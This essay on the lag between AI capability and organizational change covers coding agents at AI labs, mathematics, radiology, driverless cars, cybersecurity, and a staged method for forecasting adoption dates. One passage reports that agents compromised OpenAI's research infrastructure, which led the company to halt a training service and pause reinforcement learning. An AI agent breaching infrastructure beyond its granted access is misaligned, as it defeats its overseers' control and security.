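AI laboratories have nearly all of these advantages. Their researchers work on computers, get new models first and can modify their own tools. The Next Web reports that nearly 98 percent of OpenAI's employees were using Codex by June 2026, up from about 40 percent in August 2025.

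Use per person grew even faster. According to Tunguz (2026), the median OpenAI researcher used $14 of AI a day at list prices in late March, more than $600 by mid-August, and $2,400 in October. Part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models.

OpenAI staff are more likely than Codex users at other organizations to run several agents at once. Buteau reports in *Agentic AI turns work into delegation* that about 67 percent of Codex users at organizations did not run sessions in parallel. At OpenAI, only 10.7 percent of staff worked on one thing at a time, and 28.6 percent managed five or more agents at once. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes heavy users who feel mentally worn out from supervising several agents.

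In November OpenAI published a second report estimating how often agents complete researchers' tasks without human help. The table uses the figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Task given to an agent | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% in March, 35% in October |
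| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing the code that runs models for users | 25%, August to mid-October |

Researchers gave the agents these tasks because they wanted the work done, so the results are closer to ordinary use than a benchmark score is. But OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. Suppose agents complete 60 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from 26 to 72 percent, the overall success rate doubles from 23 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents. Even then, the researchers would have learned within seven months which work to delegate, which is a quick change for an organization.

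The difference between 79 and 25 percent matters for predicting when AI will "take over" software development. Both tasks are technical work at the same company, done by agents from the same maker. An alert about a training run is probably easier to check than new code in a large system that many people depend on. In the September report, high-level planning was still a tiny part of what researchers used agents for, and people still chose the research priorities.

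Fast adoption also caused trouble, and even OpenAI, which had strong reasons to hurry, had to stop some work and rebuild its controls. On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power used for their reinforcement learning fell 59 percent in a week. Researchers quickly turned to other work, and other models took up about 85 percent of the computing power this freed.

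### How much faster is the research?

More agent activity won't necessarily produce an equal gain in research, for the same reason that faster targeting with Maven won't necessarily make strikes equally faster. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, such as choosing ideas and interpreting results, even instant coding would only double their speed. Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses this kind of model to explain how a laboratory's code output can rise much more than its research output, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

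METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure the result from outside. METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports. It tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration.

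The estimate drops to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Still, no previous outside study of a laboratory's speed seems to have had such access, and the team found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes very seriously the possibility that no obstacle will hold back full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. OpenAI, however, expects computing power to be a limit, and expects the tasks that agents do worst to take up more of researchers' time and become the new bottleneck.

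A faster laboratory produces better models sooner, but its customers still have to reorganize themselves. Getting better models sooner would directly help an insurer that is waiting for a more reliable system, but would help much less if it is waiting for its lawyers' approval.

### Mathematics in 2026

In February 2026 the mathematician Martin Hairer called mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible case of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, agreed with him but warned that the situation could change quickly. In May a model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. An AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, followed in September. In October OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems.

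Brandenberger and colleagues ran their survey from September 17 to October 8, and almost all respondents answered before the October release. By then, 69.9 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) also reports that 76.3 percent expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

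The researchers call the survey an informal temperature check. It spread through email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer it. Respondents who think they are less likely to stay may still stay. But the survey is good evidence that many young mathematicians changed their expectations within months.

No department had to redesign its work for this to happen. A proof is a text, and a mathematician can check it without access to a company's records. One respondent described a research group that had agreed to work on a problem with little help from AI. A visiting student heard about the problem and sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. The group lost the problem to someone using AI even though it had not adopted AI for that work itself.

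Universities and journals are changing more slowly. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that mathematicians could no longer work in the old way even if AI progress stopped today. They want hiring committees to rely more on talks, discussion and collaborative work, and less on papers alone, but this is still a proposal. One survey respondent worried that if the criteria stay the same, jobs will go to people who can afford the most powerful models.

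Checking also takes effort. The day after its October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. Mathematicians can find such an error by reading the proof or running it through proof-checking software, but a hiring committee may not find out for ten years that it picked the wrong candidate.

### The case for the usual pace

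In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They think methods, products and adoption each advance at their own speed, though they do not expect AI's effects to be small. Narayanan told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that adoption depends on how fast people can change their behavior and organizations can find new business models. Better AI models do little to speed up either.

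They expect the longest lags, lasting decades, in safety-critical work, where a mistake can kill or seriously harm someone. One example is a tool from the health-records company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected. However fast the software runs, a hospital has to wait for enough patients before it can discover a fault like that.

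Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) clarify their argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* but keep its main claim. In reply to people who cite the rapid uptake of AI tools, they argue that access can be instant but meaningful integration still takes time. They find little middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon speeds up its own development, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how technology changes society.

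oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its readership, but it doesn't make the essay wrong. Her more substantial objection, which overlaps with an earlier reply by the writer Scott Alexander, is that superintelligent AI would differ too much from earlier technologies for their history to be a guide.

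Which side is right depends on why organizations are slow. A system that could do the work of engineers and trainers would remove most of the insurer's delay if the insurer has too few of them, but much less if the delay comes from needing the consent of regulators, staff and customers. The historical lags had both causes, so neither side can settle the dispute by citing electric motors.

Events in 2026 challenged both sides. The laboratories changed how they work much faster than historical lags would suggest, although AI research seldom carries the safety risks found in medicine. Maven is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain, because selecting targets for airstrikes is extremely dangerous and the Pentagon still doubled the system's users within nine months. Safety concerns slow adoption only if someone with authority insists on them, and an organization under enough pressure may override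 them, as wartime Ukraine did when it set aside many of its testing rules. But most companies outside the laboratories had the same models and still made only shallow use of them, which is hard to explain if capability determines how quickly organizations change.

### Attackers and defenders

AI can disrupt an organization that has not adopted it, as it did the research group that lost its problem. Computer security is a more harmful case. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack.

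A criminal group has little to reorganize. It may consist of a few people with no old software to connect, no auditors and no customers to protect. It can also tolerate a failure rate that an insurer would never accept in claims software. If an agent breaks into one target in 1,000, the group can try 5,000 targets and expect five successes.

Defenders have to protect every machine. Suppose a company has 2,000 servers, and each independently has a 99.9 percent chance of receiving an urgent patch, or software fix, by Friday. The company then has about a 14 percent chance of fixing them all in time (0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135). Staff also have to locate the servers, test the patch and agree on when to interrupt service. Rushing can cause damage too. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the US director of national intelligence blamed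 an outage at the National Security Agency on work to patch flaws that AI had found.

Defenders can also use AI, and the British agency thought that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. Many victims therefore had the technology to protect themselves but had not done the necessary work, which they or their suppliers already knew how to do.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends treating security and employment differently for a related reason. Governments should base security measures on what AI can do and on whether it shifts the balance between attackers and defenders, while workforce policy can respond to effects that have already appeared in the labor market. When an AI system breaks into a computer in a test, few stages lie between the demonstration and the harm, so the test is better evidence of how soon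 effects will follow than a demonstration of AI settling an insurance claim.

### Conditions for fast change

| Work | How soon someone finds a mistake | Who has to agree to use AI | What has to change around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding at an AI laboratory | Often within minutes, by running tests | The researcher | Mainly security controls |
| Proving theorems | Hours to months; proof-checking software helps | One mathematician or an outside company | Very little |
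| Hiring mathematicians | Years | Committees, universities and funders | The standards for judging good work |
| Attacking computers | Almost at once | A small group | Very little |
| Defending computers | Sometimes only after an attack | Many departments and suppliers | Inventories, testing and maintenance schedules |
| Settling insurance claims | Weeks or months, if the customer objects | Managers, lawyers and regulators | Records, payment rules and jobs |

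In the fast cases, failures are easy to recover from, results are quick to check, and few people need to be persuaded. An attacker can ignore a failed attempt, and a programmer can delete bad code, but a hospital can't take back a missed diagnosis. One of these advantages alone may not be enough. A bank could find out within seconds that an AI system had sent money to the wrong account and still be unable to recover it.

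Organizations can change some of these conditions themselves. Programmers' automated tests, for example, now make it safer to let agents write code. The insurer could cap automatic payments at $500, check a random tenth of them each week and let one regional manager change the rules. Small water claims would then resemble coding more than hospital care, even if the insurer kept its current model.

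## How should a forecaster turn a demonstration into a date?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, according to The New Republic.

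The ten years have now passed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 jobs for radiologists, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

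### What did Hinton get wrong?

Hinton later said he had been speaking only about image analysis. He was partly right about that, and early. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases. But most models look for one finding in one type of image, and accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply training data.

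The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The advice depended on several other conditions. Hospitals would have to be free to use AI without a doctor, but Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, pays only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and some malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that software makes on its own. Reading scans would also have to be most of a radiologist's job, but Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time on it.

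Demand for scans would also have to stay about the same, but radiologists' caseloads grew 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. With that growth, Hinton could have been entirely right about the images and still have given bad advice. If AI had halved reading time everywhere, it would have freed 18 percent of radiologists' time, but with 25 percent more cases, hospitals would still have needed slightly more of their time than before (1.25 × 0.82 ≈ 1.03).

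The dispute has since shifted toward regulation. In April 2026 the head of New York City's public hospitals said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulators allowed it (Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026)). His counterpart for radiology in Los Angeles County called this unrealistic, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Both run large public systems, so ignorance of how hospitals work is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

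### Driverless cars

Makers of self-driving cars also overestimated how soon their cars would drive themselves. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted a million robotaxis for the following year. Neither happened, mainly because the software still needed a person to watch it. Ford planned a driverless taxi service for 2021, then closed Argo AI, the company developing its system, in 2022.

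Google's self-driving car project shows a different delay. In October 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of its cars, which had no steering wheel or pedals. The company, by then called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the general public five years later, in part of Phoenix. It has since added other cities one at a time, and in each it needs maps, permits, depots and a record of safe driving. A competitor, Cruise, lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the service the next year. In late 2026 driverless taxis still operated only in particular cities. Although the 2015 ride was genuine, an observer could not have learned from it whether the next step would take one year or ten.

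### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters have also made large errors by expecting progress too late. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent forecasting records) when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance and specialists 8.6 percent, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

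Forecasts about research mathematics missed by more. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (VentureBeat, 2026) reports that AI helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November.

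Two recent scorecards of AI forecasts seem to contradict each other. Todd finds that nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred, while AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades public predictions, counted only one success among five settled forecasts in September. Much of the difference comes from which predictions they scored. The Ledger collects the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and three of its four misses were about work: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90 percent of code, and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Todd mostly scored forecasts of benchmark results and AI companies' revenue.

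Forecasters did better on his few questions about use and effects. Most expected workers to use AI on 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Most also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. So recent forecasts were furthest off on capability, a little low on use, and about right on effects, though a handful of questions over 18 months is too few to establish a rule.

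The 2022 tournament offers some support from outside AI, since the same people who underestimated AI progress on benchmarks overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Unlike improving a benchmark score, producing hydrogen this way requires new plants and equipment.

### Name the milestone

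A forecaster should start by writing down an event that a stranger could check, such as "By 2035, a quarter of US hospitals will let software sign reports on routine chest X-rays without a doctor," rather than "AI will replace radiologists." The specific version also makes it clear that regulators and insurers must act first.

Small changes in the wording of a forecasting question can affect the predicted date more than knowledge of the technology does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Some of the 69-year gap may represent time for adoption, but much of it probably comes from how people respond to the two phrases.

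The forecast *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tries to define a capability by the choice it would lead a company to make. Its "Automated Coder" exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. This definition is closer to real work than a test score is, although nobody outside the company could easily check whether it had been met.

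### Choose comparable cases

The next step is to find past changes that went through similar stages and record how long each stage took. For a forecast about a hospital, mammography is a better comparison than electric motors. In the 1990s, companies developed simple software that marked suspicious areas on breast X-rays, and in trials doctors did better with the software than without it. The US regulator approved it in 1998. In 2001, Medicare began paying radiologists about $7 more per screening for using it, and by 2010 they used it on about 74 percent of mammograms.

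The mammography software took twelve years to go from approval to widespread use, with an extra Medicare payment to encourage it. But patients did not benefit. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors performed 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. A forecaster could have correctly predicted adoption from the trials and still been wrong to expect better diagnosis.

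Another change in the same departments went much faster. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists' productivity rose 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. Digital images removed a delay without requiring doctors to trust a machine's judgment. Since the speed of change can vary this much within one specialty, a forecaster should give a range that reflects both cases instead of picking the one that suits the argument. Famous cases also overrepresent technologies that succeeded slowly.

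A trend line is often the better guide to the capability itself. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### Give each stage a range

The table applies the method to two invented projects that start in December 2026. In the first, a software company hands AI a self-contained task, updating old programs when a component they rely on changes. In the second, a hospital redesigns its work so that AI reads routine scans and radiologists spend their time on difficult cases and patients. Each entry gives low, likely and high durations, with their average in brackets.

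| Stage | Software task (months) | Hospital redesign (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Usable product | 0, 1, 5 (2) | 1, 2, 6 (3) |
| Trial | 1, 2, 3 (2) | 1, 2, 3 (2) |
| Routine use | 1, 2, 6 (3) | 1, 2, 3 (2) |
| Organizational redesign | 0, 1, 5 (2) | 2, 4, 9 (5) |
| Visible effect | 1, 3, 5 (3) | 0.5, 1, 1.5 (1) |
| Total | 12 | 13 |

The averages add up to 12 months for the software task, which gives a date of December 2027, and 13 years for the hospital, which gives the end of 2039. In several rows the high is further from the likely value than the low is, because a stage can overrun by years but can't take less than zero time. The totals therefore exceed the sums of the likely values, which are 9 months and 11 years.

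Adding all the lows and all the highs would give the hospital a range of 5.5 to 22.5 years. That is too wide, since the stages are very unlikely to all go as well as possible or all go as badly as possible. A simple alternative treats the length of each stage as a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line from the low value *a* to the likely value *b* and falls in a straight line to the high value *c*. Its variance is (a² + b² + c² − ab − ac − bc)/18. If the stages are independent, their variances add up. For the hospital the sum is about 3.7, so the standard deviation is 1.9 years, and the middle 80 percent of outcomes runs from roughly 10.5 to 15.5 years.

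But the stages are probably not independent. A hospital with badly organized records will have trouble with the product, the trial and the roll-out. If all five stages ran early or late together, the same 80 percent range would be about 8.5 to 18 years. For the software task it would be about 6.5 to 18 months, compared with 9 to 15 if the stages were independent. The right range is probably between these two cases, so forecasters who treat the stages as independent will be too confident.

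These figures also apply only if the project finishes. If the hospital has a 30 percent chance of giving up, the chance of completion by the middle date falls from 50 percent to 35 percent (0.7 × 0.5).

### If AI halves integration time

Suppose AI halves the technical work of connecting a system to existing software and records. In the software project, that work takes both months of the product stage and two of the three months before routine use. Halving those four months saves two, so the date moves from December to October 2027.

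In the hospital it takes one of the three years in the product stage and one of the two in the roll-out, and clearance, insurance and training take the rest. Halving it saves one year, which moves the date from the end of 2039 to the end of 2038. The hospital saves more time than the software company, but its lag falls by only 8 percent, compared with 17 percent for the company.

The result depends on what counts as integration. If AI could also halve the five years of redesign, by planning new rosters and getting staff to agree to them sooner, the hospital would finish in mid-2036. Much of the disagreement over how fast AI will spread is about whether it can shorten redesign that much.

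### Why adding up the stages can be too slow

Organizations can start one stage before finishing the previous one. If the hospital begins its redesign when the trial starts, the five years of redesign run alongside the four years of trial and roll-out. The total falls from 13 years to 9 (3 + 5 + 1), or slightly more, because the hospital has to wait for whichever finishes last.

New organizations can skip the redesign. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes new "AI-native" radiology practices, which claim to make radiologists more efficient and, in some cases, to improve diagnosis. These practices have no old rosters to negotiate, although they still need clearance, insurance and customers. If hospitals sent their routine scans to such practices, the work would change well before most hospitals had reorganized.

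The first success also comes much sooner than the typical one. If each of 50 hospitals independently has a 5 percent chance of finishing within eight years, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A forecaster should therefore specify whether a date is for the first hospital, the median hospital or the whole country.

Adding up the stages can also give a date that is too early, because organizations sometimes repeat a stage. In the United States, a company that retrains a medical model needs new approval even if the regulator cleared the earlier version. A hospital that wants the latest model may return to the first stage in the table.

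### Revise the forecast

The forecaster should use each piece of evidence to update the estimate for the stage it concerns. A better model shortens the expected wait for a usable product and perhaps the expected length of the trial. It shortens the estimate for the redesign only if there is a reason to think the model will speed that up too. If the trial takes twice as long as expected, the forecaster should also lengthen the estimates for later stages, because whatever slowed the trial may slow them too.

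Capability forecasts now need revising within months. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours, up from about 1.5 hours when the survey began.

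### Signs that an organization has really changed

Announcements and user counts are weak evidence about the later stages. Better evidence comes from changes that take an organization money or effort to make and would be hard to undo.

| Sign | Where to look | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten job descriptions and promotion rules | Job advertisements, union agreements | Managers now expect different work from people |
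| New doctrine and training | Manuals, exercises, course requirements | Newcomers learn the new method as the normal one |
| Retired systems | Canceled maintenance contracts, closed units | Staff can no longer go back to the old way |
| Permanent budgets | Departments' regular accounts | The work no longer depends on an innovation fund |
| Changed liability | Insurance contracts, payment rules | Somebody has agreed to answer for mistakes |

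Suppose a forecaster gives a hospital a 20 percent chance of completing its redesign within ten years. Suppose also that 90 percent of hospitals that will succeed issue press releases about AI, as do 70 percent of those that won't. Seeing a press release raises the estimate only to 24 percent (0.18 ÷ 0.74). If 60 percent of the successful hospitals and 10 percent of the others have retired an old system and moved AI into the permanent budget, seeing both changes raises the estimate from 20 percent to 60 percent (0.12 ÷ 0.20). These rates are invented, but the reasoning holds for any sign that seldom appears without real change.

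The current signs in radiology are mixed. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions for diagnostic radiologists in 2025, so they evidently expect to need radiologists for many years. A change in Medicare's rule on final readings would be a strong sign that this need won't last as long.

No single sign is enough. The mammography software was widely used for years under a permanent payment without finding more cancer, so even a lasting budget is evidence of adoption but not of benefit. The US Army's official policy for a decade was to pair helicopters with drones, but some units left the drones behind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also advises against letting indicators trigger a response automatically, because AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable and policy barely changed.

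### Reading current forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly means AI that can do the full range of human mental work, but forecasters define it differently. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts "Minimal AGI," a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at more than 50 percent and provisionally estimated it at 65 percent, according to the news site Digg. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI, meaning human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

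The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast, published in June, gives much later dates for AGI but also defines it much more strictly. The median expert date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labor, and beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful tasks. More than half the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

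The dates also assume that this happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. Without that assumption, the panel's numbers imply roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. Legg and the panel may disagree less than the headlines suggest, although a different definition alone probably doesn't explain a gap of two decades.

| Forecast | What must happen | Stage | What it leaves out |
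|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | A system can do typical people's cognitive tasks | Capability | Products, adoption and effects |
| Hassabis | A system has broad human-level abilities | Capability | Products, adoption and effects |
| Panel's date for AGI | A system on sale beats top professionals at a limited cost | Capability and a usable product | Adoption and effects |
| Panel's rating of AI in 2040 | AI has a given level of impact on society | Effects | Which organizations change, and how |
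| Executives | Productivity and staffing change at their own firms | Effects | New firms, and anything beyond three years |

The panel also forecast AI's effects directly. On average, experts gave a 70 percent chance that by 2040 AI would have at least the impact of a "technology of the century", such as electricity. That includes a 35 percent chance of a greater impact. So they expect that very large effects will probably arrive before AGI as they define it. An organization can change a great deal by using a system that still falls short of the best professionals in some occupations.

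Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over three years. This is compatible with Legg's forecast, because if Minimal AGI appeared at the end of 2027, a firm that needed even two years to reorganize would show little effect before the executives' forecast period ended. AI company leaders have generally predicted progress a little too early, by Todd's count, while most other forecasters have predicted capabilities too late. The executives' forecast has a weakness too, since few executives have yet seen a gain from AI to judge by.

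Few surveys connect forecasts of what AI will be able to do with forecasts of its effects on society. In a small pilot, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what effects on society they would expect if AI achieved particular test results. Such questions can show whether people disagree about the technology or about its effects, which a single date cannot show.

### What the lag means for policy

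A lag gives governments time to watch what happens before they respond to lost jobs. Acting on a demonstration alone can do harm. A doctor in training who wrote for The New Republic knows people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's, and the United States now has too few radiologists. Rules written too early can also discourage useful applications and favor large companies that can afford to comply.

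But the help has to exist before people need it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that better unemployment insurance and retraining take years of legislation and administration. When to start should therefore depend on the early end of the range. If a program takes four years to build, a government should begin once there is a serious chance of large effects within four years, even if the middle estimate is ten. The same reasoning applies to careers. An American who started medical school in 2026 would finish training in radiology in about 2035 or 2036, near the early end of the hospital's range and a few years before its middle date.

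The lag can also end abruptly. Hospitals that each need to reorganize in their own way will finish at different times. But if a thousand hospitals have done most of the work and are waiting for Medicare to pay for scans that no doctor has read, one new rule could let them all change in the same year. Employment figures would look normal until the rule changed. Officials should track how many organizations are held up by the same obstacle, as well as how many have changed.

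Misuse needs a separate timetable because criminals have little to reorganize, so slow adoption elsewhere gives their targets no extra time. Governments need to test models for these threats before release and plan defenses around the date the capability appears. They can wait for more evidence before responding to effects on jobs, provided they use that time to build what a response would require.
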